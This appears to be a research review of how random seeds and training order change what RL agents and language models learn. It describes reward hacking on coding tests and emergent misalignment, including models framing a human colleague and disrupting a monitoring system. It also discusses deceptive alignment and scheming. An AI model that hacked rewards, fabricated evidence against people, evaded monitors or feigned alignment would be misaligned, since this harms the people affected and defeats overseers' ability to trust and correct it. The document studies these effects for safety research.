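One remedy is to train agents more often on situations where a wrong goal leads to a low reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such situations may not be enough. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. If the reward for finding the cheese is at most 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward could therefore produce a mouse that seeks the cheese or one that seeks the corner.

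Minimax-regret training instead uses a second program, the adversary, to find mazes where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. The agent then trains on those mazes. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep choosing mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent that comes close to minimizing its worst-case regret must also do nearly as well as possible on the intended goal, for any mix of mazes that the adversary could have chosen.

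In their experiments, agents given ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes learned the wrong goal unless revealing mazes made up about 10% of the mix in two tasks, or about 1% in a third. In the cheese task, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when only 1% of the mazes were revealing. The most advanced method worked in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing, but it had to be given the best possible return in each maze. When it estimated this return from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests, where good attempts were rare.

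This kind of training should make the seed less likely to change the goal, because agents with the wrong goal would earn less reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report averages across seeds, so they don't test this directly. The method also depends on a correct reward in the situations that reveal which goal an agent has learned. For the agents in the yellow-line experiment, the training would have to include mazes with red lines and yellow gems, and reward only the lines. An agent can learn to exploit a faulty reward, as in the reward hacking by language models covered in the next section.

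### Is a colour channel really a goal?

A preference for one colour channel may be more of a perceptual shortcut than a goal. The agent may still be trying to reach the line but recognizing it by a poor cue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek partly accept this point. They say their simple maze may not have been varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape.

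By the behavioural definition, though, the agent's preference counts as a goal. The agent can find the gem in mazes it has never seen, which takes more than a habit such as always turning left. We cannot tell from the definition whether the agent mistook the gem for a line, but either way, a designer who wanted it to seek lines gets an agent that seeks gems.

Evidence from inside one network gives some support to the idea that maze agents have more than a fixed set of reactions. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese near the top right corner. They found 11 places in the network where activity tracked the position of the cheese. By changing a single number out of 32,768, they could often make the agent walk to a different part of the maze, as if the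 cheese were there. This worked only for some locations, and the network seemed to have other ways of tracking the cheese.

The same agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues could predict which it would choose 82% of the time from three distances in the maze. Always guessing the cheese would have been right 71% of the time. A single agent can therefore have several goals and pursue different ones in different situations. Two seeds might produce agents that have the same goals and differ only in how close the cheese has to be before they go for it.

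This evidence comes from an agent that learned to find cheese, so it doesn't show what the yellow-line agents had learned. Offering each agent a yellow line and a yellow gem together could help distinguish a mistake from a preference. If an agent consistently chooses the line, it can tell the two apart, so when it takes the yellow gem over a red line, it is probably not mistaking the gem for a line. If it chooses each equally often, its choices alone would not show whether it is unable to distinguish the shapes or is pursuing anything yellow.

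## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning diverge between runs?

Language models trained by reinforcement learning do diverge between runs, though often more in behaviour than in score. In several experiments, repeated runs with the same training setup reached final scores within about a percentage point of each other. But such runs can start to cheat at quite different times, and can behave differently in situations outside training. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models and a handful of runs.

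### Which strategies does training amplify?

Most of the agents in earlier sections began with random weights, but a language model begins reinforcement learning after being pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. It can therefore already attempt a problem in several ways, and reinforcement learning mostly makes some of them more common.

This shortens the wait for a first success. Suppose each update uses 256 attempts. A strategy that the model uses once in 1,000 attempts appears in about 23% of updates, so it first appears after four or five updates on average. At once in 100,000 attempts, the average wait is about 390 updates, and whether a run finds the strategy in time can again depend on chance.

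*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) tracked which strategies come to dominate during reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical documents and up to three collections of worked solutions, each with a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 solve problems with computer code, while OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on school maths questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With every mixture of data, one format quickly displaced the others.

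The most accurate format usually won, even if it was not the most common. One model with 150 million parameters (weights) initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but TinyGSM took over. A simplified model shows why. If a model uses two formats in shares s and 1 − s, with accuracies c₁ and c₂, the basic policy gradient changes the gap between their logits by an average of

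$$2a\,s(1-s)\,(c_1-c_2)$$

where a is the step size. The more accurate format gains ground whatever its share, and the shares affect only the speed.

This assumes that the accuracies stay fixed, but in practice they change. When the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining was doubled, the model started with similar shares and was still more accurate with TinyGSM, yet the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant and the final accuracy was lower. Model size also affected the outcome. A model with a billion parameters, pretrained on all three collections, switched to ordinary language, although that was its rarest format and TinyGSM was more accurate at the start. In a smaller model that mostly used the TinyGSM format, some ordinary-language answers remained under a stronger KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point.

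These experiments varied the data and model size, but not the seed. The winner changes somewhere between the two amounts of OpenMathInstruct1, and the seed could plausibly determine the winner near that point, but *Echo Chamber* does not test this.

A reasoning style can also spread because it suits the problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that could reason in two styles trained on mixtures of two kinds of problem. The models learned to match the style to the problem, so each style's share ended up close to the share of problems it suited. A style can therefore become more common without replacing the other.

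### How closely do scores repeat?

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per recipe. The standard deviation of the final score was at most about half a percentage point for models with 32 billion parameters, which scored near 62%, and about 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion. *LODESTAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the prompts of a question-answering system. Repeating a run with the same seed changed its average score by 0.0010, while the standard deviation across three orderings of the training questions was 0.0054.

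Some recipes are less repeatable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning recipe whose scores varied between seeds by about twice the test's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. The researchers had been comparing recipes on differences smaller than the variation between seeds.

### When does a run start to cheat?

Reward hacking means earning reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs that used GRPO to train models to solve programming problems. The runs covered 33 recipes and two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

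In 305 of the runs, the prompt named a function, run_tests, that would check the model's solution, but did not include its code. The model could write its own run_tests, and a solution that passed it earned the full reward. In the other 20 runs, passing the examples printed in the problem was enough, so the model could hard-code the expected answers.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all affected the onset. How often a model hacked before training did not determine it, and in one comparison the model that hacked more at first reached onset later.

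Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe. The researchers trained the larger model ten times on each of eight recipes, then repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by an average of 23.5%. If onsets follow a bell curve, the standard deviation across single runs is roughly 40% of the typical onset. When training stops at a recipe's median onset, about half of the runs will have already crossed the threshold.

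### Simulating the onset

The SimHack simulator predicts the onset without running the recipe. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities and updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here Sₜ holds the probabilities at step t, and Bₜ is the batch. The factor α multiplies each probability separately, which strengthens or weakens what the model already does. The term β adds to the probabilities directly, and a hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others. The simulator then rescales the three numbers for each problem so they add to 1. The researchers fit α and β to a few real runs. Their working version applies the same kind of update to logits and smooths it over time.

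Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, hacks it 2% of the time and fails the other 78%. If α is 1.1 for correct attempts, 1.5 for hacks and 1 for failures, and β adds 0.01 to hacks, the rates become 0.22, 0.04 and 0.78. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 21%, 4% and 75%, so one update nearly doubles the rate of hacking.

Whether a batch contains a hack for training to reinforce depends partly on chance. A model that hacks on 2% of its attempts has a 28% chance of producing at least one hack in 16 attempts at a problem, and a 73% chance in 64. This fits the finding that more attempts per problem can make hacking start earlier.

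Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model on a single recipe, then used it to predict the larger model's onset on the eight recipes. Its predicted medians were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for five real runs. It also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 versus 0.67.

A simulation can predict the median better than five real runs can, partly because five runs give a noisy median, while the simulator can average out much of its own randomness over 100 simulated runs. Both methods also had to predict the median of only five other runs, so even a perfect forecast would have shown some error. Both had zero error on one recipe, probably because its runs did not reach the threshold before training ended. Without that recipe, the error is about 13% for the simulation and 27% for the real runs.

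Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to pick four orderings of the problems, which in real training delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary orderings. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come later, when few correct attempts compete with the hacks. Changes to the training recipe could therefore have a larger effect than the variation between runs, at least for these two loopholes.

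### A computer-use agent with two outcomes

Runs in SimHack differ in when a behaviour takes over, but Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found runs that differed in whether they learned a behaviour at all. They trained Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots, to correct specific mistakes on copies of real sites. One of the harder corrections was to click a filter for remote jobs, which the model often treated as already on.

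Ten training runs seemed to form two groups, though the evidence for this is weak. About 60% of the runs clicked the filter on roughly 80% of the test screens, and about 40% did so on roughly 9%. A test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07, meaning that a single-peaked distribution would look at least this divided in about 7% of samples of ten. With five runs, p was 0.38. Sahu and Pandey also trained an identical setup twice, and it scored 5% the first time and 86% the second, which is better evidence of instability.

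They then trained the model on three separately collected batches of data, with eight seeds per batch, for three corrections. The shares of variance below are calculated from the standard deviations they report.

| Correction | Average success | Data drawn | Run-to-run residual | Training seed | Test screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after placing an order | 79% | 16% | 53% | 8% | 23% |
| Fill in the right field | 72% | 21% | 35% | 9% | 35% |
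| Click the remote-jobs filter | 29% | 48% | 34% | 10% | 7% |

The training seed explained at most about 10% of the variance, but "seed" has a narrow meaning here. In the broader sense used elsewhere in this report, chance differences between runs also include differences in the data, which came from the agent's own earlier attempts, and the residual variation left after accounting for the data and the seed. Three batches are also very few for estimating how much batches vary.

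The way researchers vary the data can hide divergence between runs. Sahu and Pandey found that three of ten runs scored below 10% when they collected independent batches, but none of 24 did when they drew smaller samples from one batch, which also halved the spread.

This training was only partly reinforcement learning. For the filter, it combined a GRPO update with imitation of corrections from a second model. For the right field, the main experiment used imitation alone. In separate tests of the two parts on the stopping task, the model learned nothing from reward alone in three runs, because it never tried to stop and so had no success to reinforce. Imitation alone worked every time. The results are therefore better evidence about the reliability of fine-tuning in general than about reinforcement learning.

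The instability also depended on the model. Fara-7B, a smaller computer-use model, learned the same click in 71% to 100% of tests across four settings. Holo3 made the correct click in only 1.4% of samples before training, and Sahu and Pandey attribute its collapses to this low rate.

### How much do pretraining runs differ?

Reinforcement learning runs usually start from the same pretrained model, so they share any effects of chance during pretraining. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, and the average loss it reaches hardly depends on the seed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of small models had a standard deviation of about 0.008 between runs. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order produced nearly the same spread.

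Models with nearly equal loss can still make different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. They measured how far apart the models' probabilities for the next word were, and found four phases:

- Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every word.
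- From step 16 to 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each word is.
- From step 256 to about 2,000, they grew apart as they began to use context, even though every model was improving.
- After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

The models agreed most on common words and on words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they ended further apart than they started.

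Specific abilities can differ much more between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump in ability.

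The researchers found a similar split in real language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 with random weights, then continued pretraining 80 copies on each mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. The others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All 80 copies learned the format when questions made up more than 20% of the data. In a model three times larger, all 80 copies learned it with only 10%.

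Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause in the network's attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier words. They followed ten training runs of the Pythia language model at each size, each with a different seed, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and the rest learned it suddenly, at widely varying training steps. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

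Each jump coincided with a change in what certain heads attended to. In the repetition task, one head had to attend to the previous item and another had to find the item to copy. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the same model just before it, they recovered most of the new ability. The model had therefore already learned most of what it needed but lacked the right connections. This resembles waiting for a sparse reward, although no reward is involved.

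Differences from pretraining can also survive later training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested which prompts get past a model's safety training. They took models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets and ran the same safety training twice from each, producing 150 models. The correlation between two models' weak points was 0.984 when they came from the same pretraining run and 0.811 when they came from different runs on the same data. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779.

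The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the resulting models were barely more alike than models with different seeds. The safety training used fixed examples, with the seed changing only their order, and stopped before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could separate models further because each model generates its own data. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it can, since their restored arithmetic models came to differ widely in how often they admitted failure.

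### Does misaligned behaviour repeat?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests sometimes also behaves badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, they trained four models on about 70,000 artificial documents describing loopholes in the tests, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to cheat with both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did.

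| Model | Overall misalignment score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the colleague test, a trading assistant can gain influence by inventing evidence against a human employee. In the monitoring test, the model can try to stop a system that would detect misalignment. For both Olmo models, the seed that led to more framing of the employee led to less disruption of the monitoring system, so the overall scores differ less between seeds than the behaviour on each test does.

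Two seeds are too few to show how much results vary. The researchers also chose the test checkpoint by hand, soon after hacking peaked, which may have added to the differences. If each rate comes from 100 trials, the gap between 65% and 39% is much too large to be sampling error, while the gap between 25% and 15% could be chance. When they repeated the experiment with hints about the loopholes in the prompt, the order for Olmo 7B reversed, with 44% for seed 1 and 71% for seed 2.

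In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used more runs per recipe but only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and combined ten measures of misalignment into a score from 0 to 1. Five runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four others began with a model already trained on documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. The researchers hoped this would prevent misalignment, but these runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

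The two ranges do not overlap. If the documents made no difference, the ranges would separate in this direction only once in 126 times. The recipe therefore mattered more than variation between runs, although runs of the same recipe still differed by up to 0.18. Runs that never learned to hack showed no rise in misalignment, so chance can affect a model's later behaviour by determining whether it discovers the hack. A combined score could also hide differences between individual tests, like those Golechha and colleagues found.

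### Repeated runs of the largest models

Developers rarely publish repeated training runs of frontier-scale models. The largest model with repeated runs in these experiments was GPT-OSS-120B, which Golechha and colleagues trained with two seeds. The most advanced commercial models cost far more to train. Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced only the last layers of their language models because training many large models from scratch was too expensive.

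Larger models were more consistent in several of the experiments, including those on code, multiple-choice questions and repeated sequences. This may not hold for misaligned behaviour, because those experiments mostly measured whether a model had learned a skill. If every large model learns the skill, their results will vary little, but the models can still differ in how they use it.

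## Does variation between seeds show that training is path-dependent?

Comparing seeds cannot settle whether training is path-dependent, that is, whether its details and order affect how the final model behaves. This is true whether the seeds' results differ or agree, because the comparison shows how chance affects a fixed training procedure, but not what would happen if someone deliberately changed the course of training.

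### Why path dependence might matter

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes of path dependence. At the maximum, what a network learns early varies between runs and largely determines the final model, because later training builds on early structures and never deletes them. Learning one feature can also make it unnecessary to learn another that serves the same purpose. At the minimum, runs produce similar final models regardless of the order in which they learn things, and late training often replaces the early structures.

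If path dependence is high, developers could test a model halfway through training, while it is still simple enough to examine, and expect the result to hold for the finished model. Corrections made at that stage should also last. But a laboratory that copied another's method with small differences might get a model with different goals. If path dependence is low, small differences between laboratories matter less, but a model that passed an early test could still change later in training.

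These consequences involve two kinds of prediction, from the half-trained model and from another run. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether one usually works when the other fails. Neither seems to have worked for Feng and colleagues, whose copies of one half-trained model came to differ widely in how often they admitted failure. Results can therefore vary between seeds without the lasting early influence that would make an early test useful.

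### The argument about deceptive alignment

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, applies the distinction to models that behave well in training only so that they can pursue some other goal later. During training, such a model behaves the same as one that shares the designers' aims, so both receive the same reward. Hubinger asks which kind of model is more likely to result from training.

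If training is highly path-dependent, the kind of model it produces depends on the steps along the way. A model first learns rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as going right instead of getting the coin, while it also learns about the world and eventually about its own training. Training could then refine the stand-ins until they match the intended goal, or make the model act on its knowledge of what the designers want. It could also turn a stand-in into a long-term goal, which would give the model a reason to do what the designers want during training. Hubinger thinks this last change is the easiest, because the model would immediately use everything it knows about its training to score well.

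With low path dependence, only the finished models matter. A deceptive model has the advantage that its goal can be very simple, but the disadvantage that it needs extra reasoning to work out how to behave. Hubinger thinks simplicity matters more. He expects deception by default whether path dependence is high or low, and thinks low path dependence is slightly more likely. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because with high path dependence developers can inspect and correct a model before it becomes deceptive.

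Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, cautions that the path may not matter if training strongly favours one kind of model and can always reach it. Training might first produce a model with long-term goals, then turn it into one that seeks reward only in the current episode, because that takes less reasoning. If having simpler goals matters more than saving reasoning, the change could go the other way. Carlsmith also doubts that the step to a long-term goal is as easy as Hubinger suggests, because gradient descent makes small changes that each have to increase reward, and a slightly longer-term goal may not earn any more.

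### When every seed agrees

Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes reinforcement learning runs with the same setup, some of which succeed while others fail. But in their list of questions for experiments to answer, Hebbar and Hubinger treat variation between seeds separately from sensitivity to small changes in the setup and to early interventions.

A reply to Hebbar and Hubinger's post points out that nearly all random starting points could lead to the same end state, while a simple change early in training could lead to a different one. In the reply's example, a small network learns to separate two groups of points. Adding a penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps, then removing it, produced a different boundary from training without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps.

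The corridor from the first section can show the same thing. Suppose the right end pays 2 and the left end pays 1, and the agent starts with an 80% probability of stepping right. With the earlier step size, fewer than one run in 10,000 would settle at the left end. But suppose the designer first removes the reward at the right end until the agent has reached the left end ten times, which takes about 200 episodes on average. By then, the probability of stepping right has fallen to about 20%. If the designer then restores the original rewards, nearly every run will still settle at the left end, where the reward is half as large.

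Comparing only ordinary runs would not reveal the effect of a small, deliberate change to training. If hundreds of runs with different seeds reach the same result, then chance rarely produces a different one. But a deliberate change is not one of those random variations, so it could still have a large effect on what the agent learns.

Another commenter accepted that a nudge might work but would not call this path dependence, because the path hardly matters among ordinary random runs. This disagreement is mostly about how to define "path dependence". The wider definition is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether an early intervention will last, or whether another laboratory's slightly different training recipe will give the same result.

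In another reply to the post, Robert Kirk adds that low path dependence is very hard to demonstrate, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Kirk expects path dependence to vary between training processes, and Hubinger agrees.

### When seeds disagree

Scores may differ between seeds only because some runs have not finished learning. When every run has the same constant chance of finding a rare reward, nearly all will find it with enough training. If they all then learn the same policy, the seed affected only how soon each run learned it. In the corridor with two rewarded ends, however, more training strengthens whichever preference an agent already has.

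Continuing the runs can help tell these cases apart, but whether training is path-dependent always depends on how long it lasts. In grokking, a network trained on arithmetic goes for a very long time without learning the general rule, then finds an exact solution. Hubinger counts this as evidence for low path dependence, because the early period seems to make no difference to the final result. But if training stopped before the network found that solution, the early period could still matter.

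### Why matching loss curves leave behaviour open

Scores can also agree very closely while behaviour differs. Benning and Döring (2026), in *Gradient Span Algorithms Make Predictable Progress in High Dimension*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the loss curves of separate runs become nearly identical as the number of weights grows. Let f_N(Xₙ) be the loss of a network with N weights after n training steps. For each n, there is a fixed number ℓₙ such that

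$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P\big(|f_N(X_n)-\ell_n|>\varepsilon\big)=0 \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon>0$$

If the network has enough weights, a run's loss at step n is therefore very unlikely to be far from the predicted loss, even though the starting weights are random.

The proof assumes that the loss is a random function with bell-curve statistics that are the same in every direction. It also assumes that the training algorithm moves along combinations of the gradients computed so far. This covers gradient descent and its common variants with momentum, but not Adam, a widely used method that rescales each weight's update separately.

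Averaging gives a rough intuition for the result. The squared length of a vector of independent random numbers is a sum of many small contributions, so it varies little relative to its mean when the vector has many entries. For 2.3 million standard normal numbers, its standard deviation is about 0.1% of its mean. Benning and Döring illustrate the result using a digit-recognition network with that many parameters. They ran three optimizers, including Adam, ten times each, and each optimizer's runs had similar loss curves over 120 steps.

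One run may therefore be enough to judge how quickly such a network reduces its loss, but it does not show what the network will do in a new situation. In the earlier example of a loss with minima at x = 1 and x = −1, two runs that start the same small distance from the origin, one to the left and one to the right, have the same loss at every step but end at different minima. If the sign of x determined behaviour in a situation that never occurred in training, the loss curves would not show the difference.

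The theorem is also consistent with the large variation between reinforcement learning scores. It assumes exact gradients of one fixed function, but policy gradients are estimated from sampled episodes, and in self-play the function changes with the opponent. A sparse reward may also depend on a few special directions in the space of weights. Benning and Döring give a counterexample of this kind, in which the loss varies along only one direction and the starting point still matters however many weights there are.

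### Is reinforcement learning the likelier source?

Another reply to Hebbar and Hubinger's post argues that the main source of path dependence relevant to safety will be a model's influence on its own training data. Models have this influence by default in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary pretraining. The corridor supports the argument, since an agent that rarely goes left gets little chance to learn about the left end. However, the same feedback helps agents correct mistakes, so it should cause lasting differences mainly where a policy stops producing the experience that would change it.

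Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence that temporary changes in the data during training can also permanently affect a network's internal representations and make it generalize worse. They repeatedly transferred the current policy into a freshly initialized network, which then experiences less of this change, and this improved performance on two sets of tasks that test generalization. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) suggests that sparse rewards could make the problem worse, because the network receives no learning signal during an early period that strongly affects what it can learn later.

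A model's training history can affect how it learns later even when the model does not choose its own data. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained 16 pairs of copies of a small language model on the same prewritten answers, in the same order and with the same number of rewards. One copy in each pair received rewards only after a particular sequence of answers, while the other received them after random answers. Both copies then learned a new task. Over the first eight updates, the copy with consistent rewards improved by an average of 8.7 percentage points more, and it improved more in every pair.

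That result concerns the speed of learning, which may not affect the final model. In a related experiment, the copies chose their own answers. Those whose rewards depended on their answers also learned a new task faster than the others, but both groups performed about equally well after 16 updates. Reinforcement learning probably adds an important source of path dependence, but these experiments don't show that it is the main one.

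### A branching experiment

Researchers could separate the effects of chance, early training and deliberate changes by training several parent runs and saving checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they would continue some copies with different seeds and others with a temporary change, such as a different order of training data. They would then finish all the copies with ordinary training and test them in new situations.

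For a measured behaviour B and checkpoint c, the variation between the ordinary copies has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(B)=\operatorname{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[B\mid c]\big)+\mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}(B\mid c)\big]$$

Training before the checkpoint determines part of the variation between runs, and chance after the checkpoint produces the rest. The effect of a deliberate change is the difference in outcome between changed and unchanged copies of the same checkpoint.

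| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Copies of each checkpoint agree, but checkpoints differ | Earlier training determined the behaviour |
| Copies of the same checkpoint differ widely | Later chance matters, so an early test is less reliable |
| Seeds agree, but the temporary change has a lasting effect | Training is path-dependent despite the agreement |
| Differences disappear with more training | Some runs were unfinished |

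*The Butterfly Effect* uses a version of this design outside reinforcement learning. It copies a partly trained network, disturbs one copy, and trains both with the same random numbers. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge. One of its main measures is whether the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. Such a rise can show that the solutions are separate, but not how they would behave in a new situation.

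Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took six copies of a partly pretrained language model and trained each on a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens (pieces of text) of pretraining, about 1% of the amount before that point. All six then received the same fine-tuning on example answers, after which they refused harmful requests at similar rates. They then received the same training on pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the copy whose pretraining ended with general web text, but by only 24 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with text about safety. Across three seeds, the standard deviations of these drops were 0.8 and 0.1 points, respectively.

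The same difference appeared when Lu and colleagues instead used GRPO to teach the two models to find greatest common divisors. Although both reached about 59% accuracy, refusal rates fell by 17 points in one model and 6 in the other.

The clearest test of path dependence trained two copies of a model on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. After further training on pairs of answers, refusals fell by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first. The order therefore affected the result, but the effect of the early safety text mostly faded. Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that sensitivity to the path and persistence of early features would occur together, but in this experiment they did not.

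The safety text also had a much weaker effect on models with more prior training. The same 500 million tokens reduced the loss of refusals by about 9 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, but by only about 0.5 points after four trillion. The seeds varied only the later stages of training, so these experiments don't show the effect of chance during pretraining.

The maze agents would be practical for a fuller test in reinforcement learning because a full training run takes only 40 minutes. Researchers could train 20 parents, save checkpoints at 10%, 50% and 90% of training, and continue training 20 copies from each checkpoint. For the next 5% of training, half of the copies would see a red line instead of a yellow one, before returning to yellow. The experiment would take about 410 GPU-hours. In the original test, most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. If the agents that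 had briefly trained with the red line chose the line instead, that would show that a preference can be path-dependent even when most seeds agree on it.
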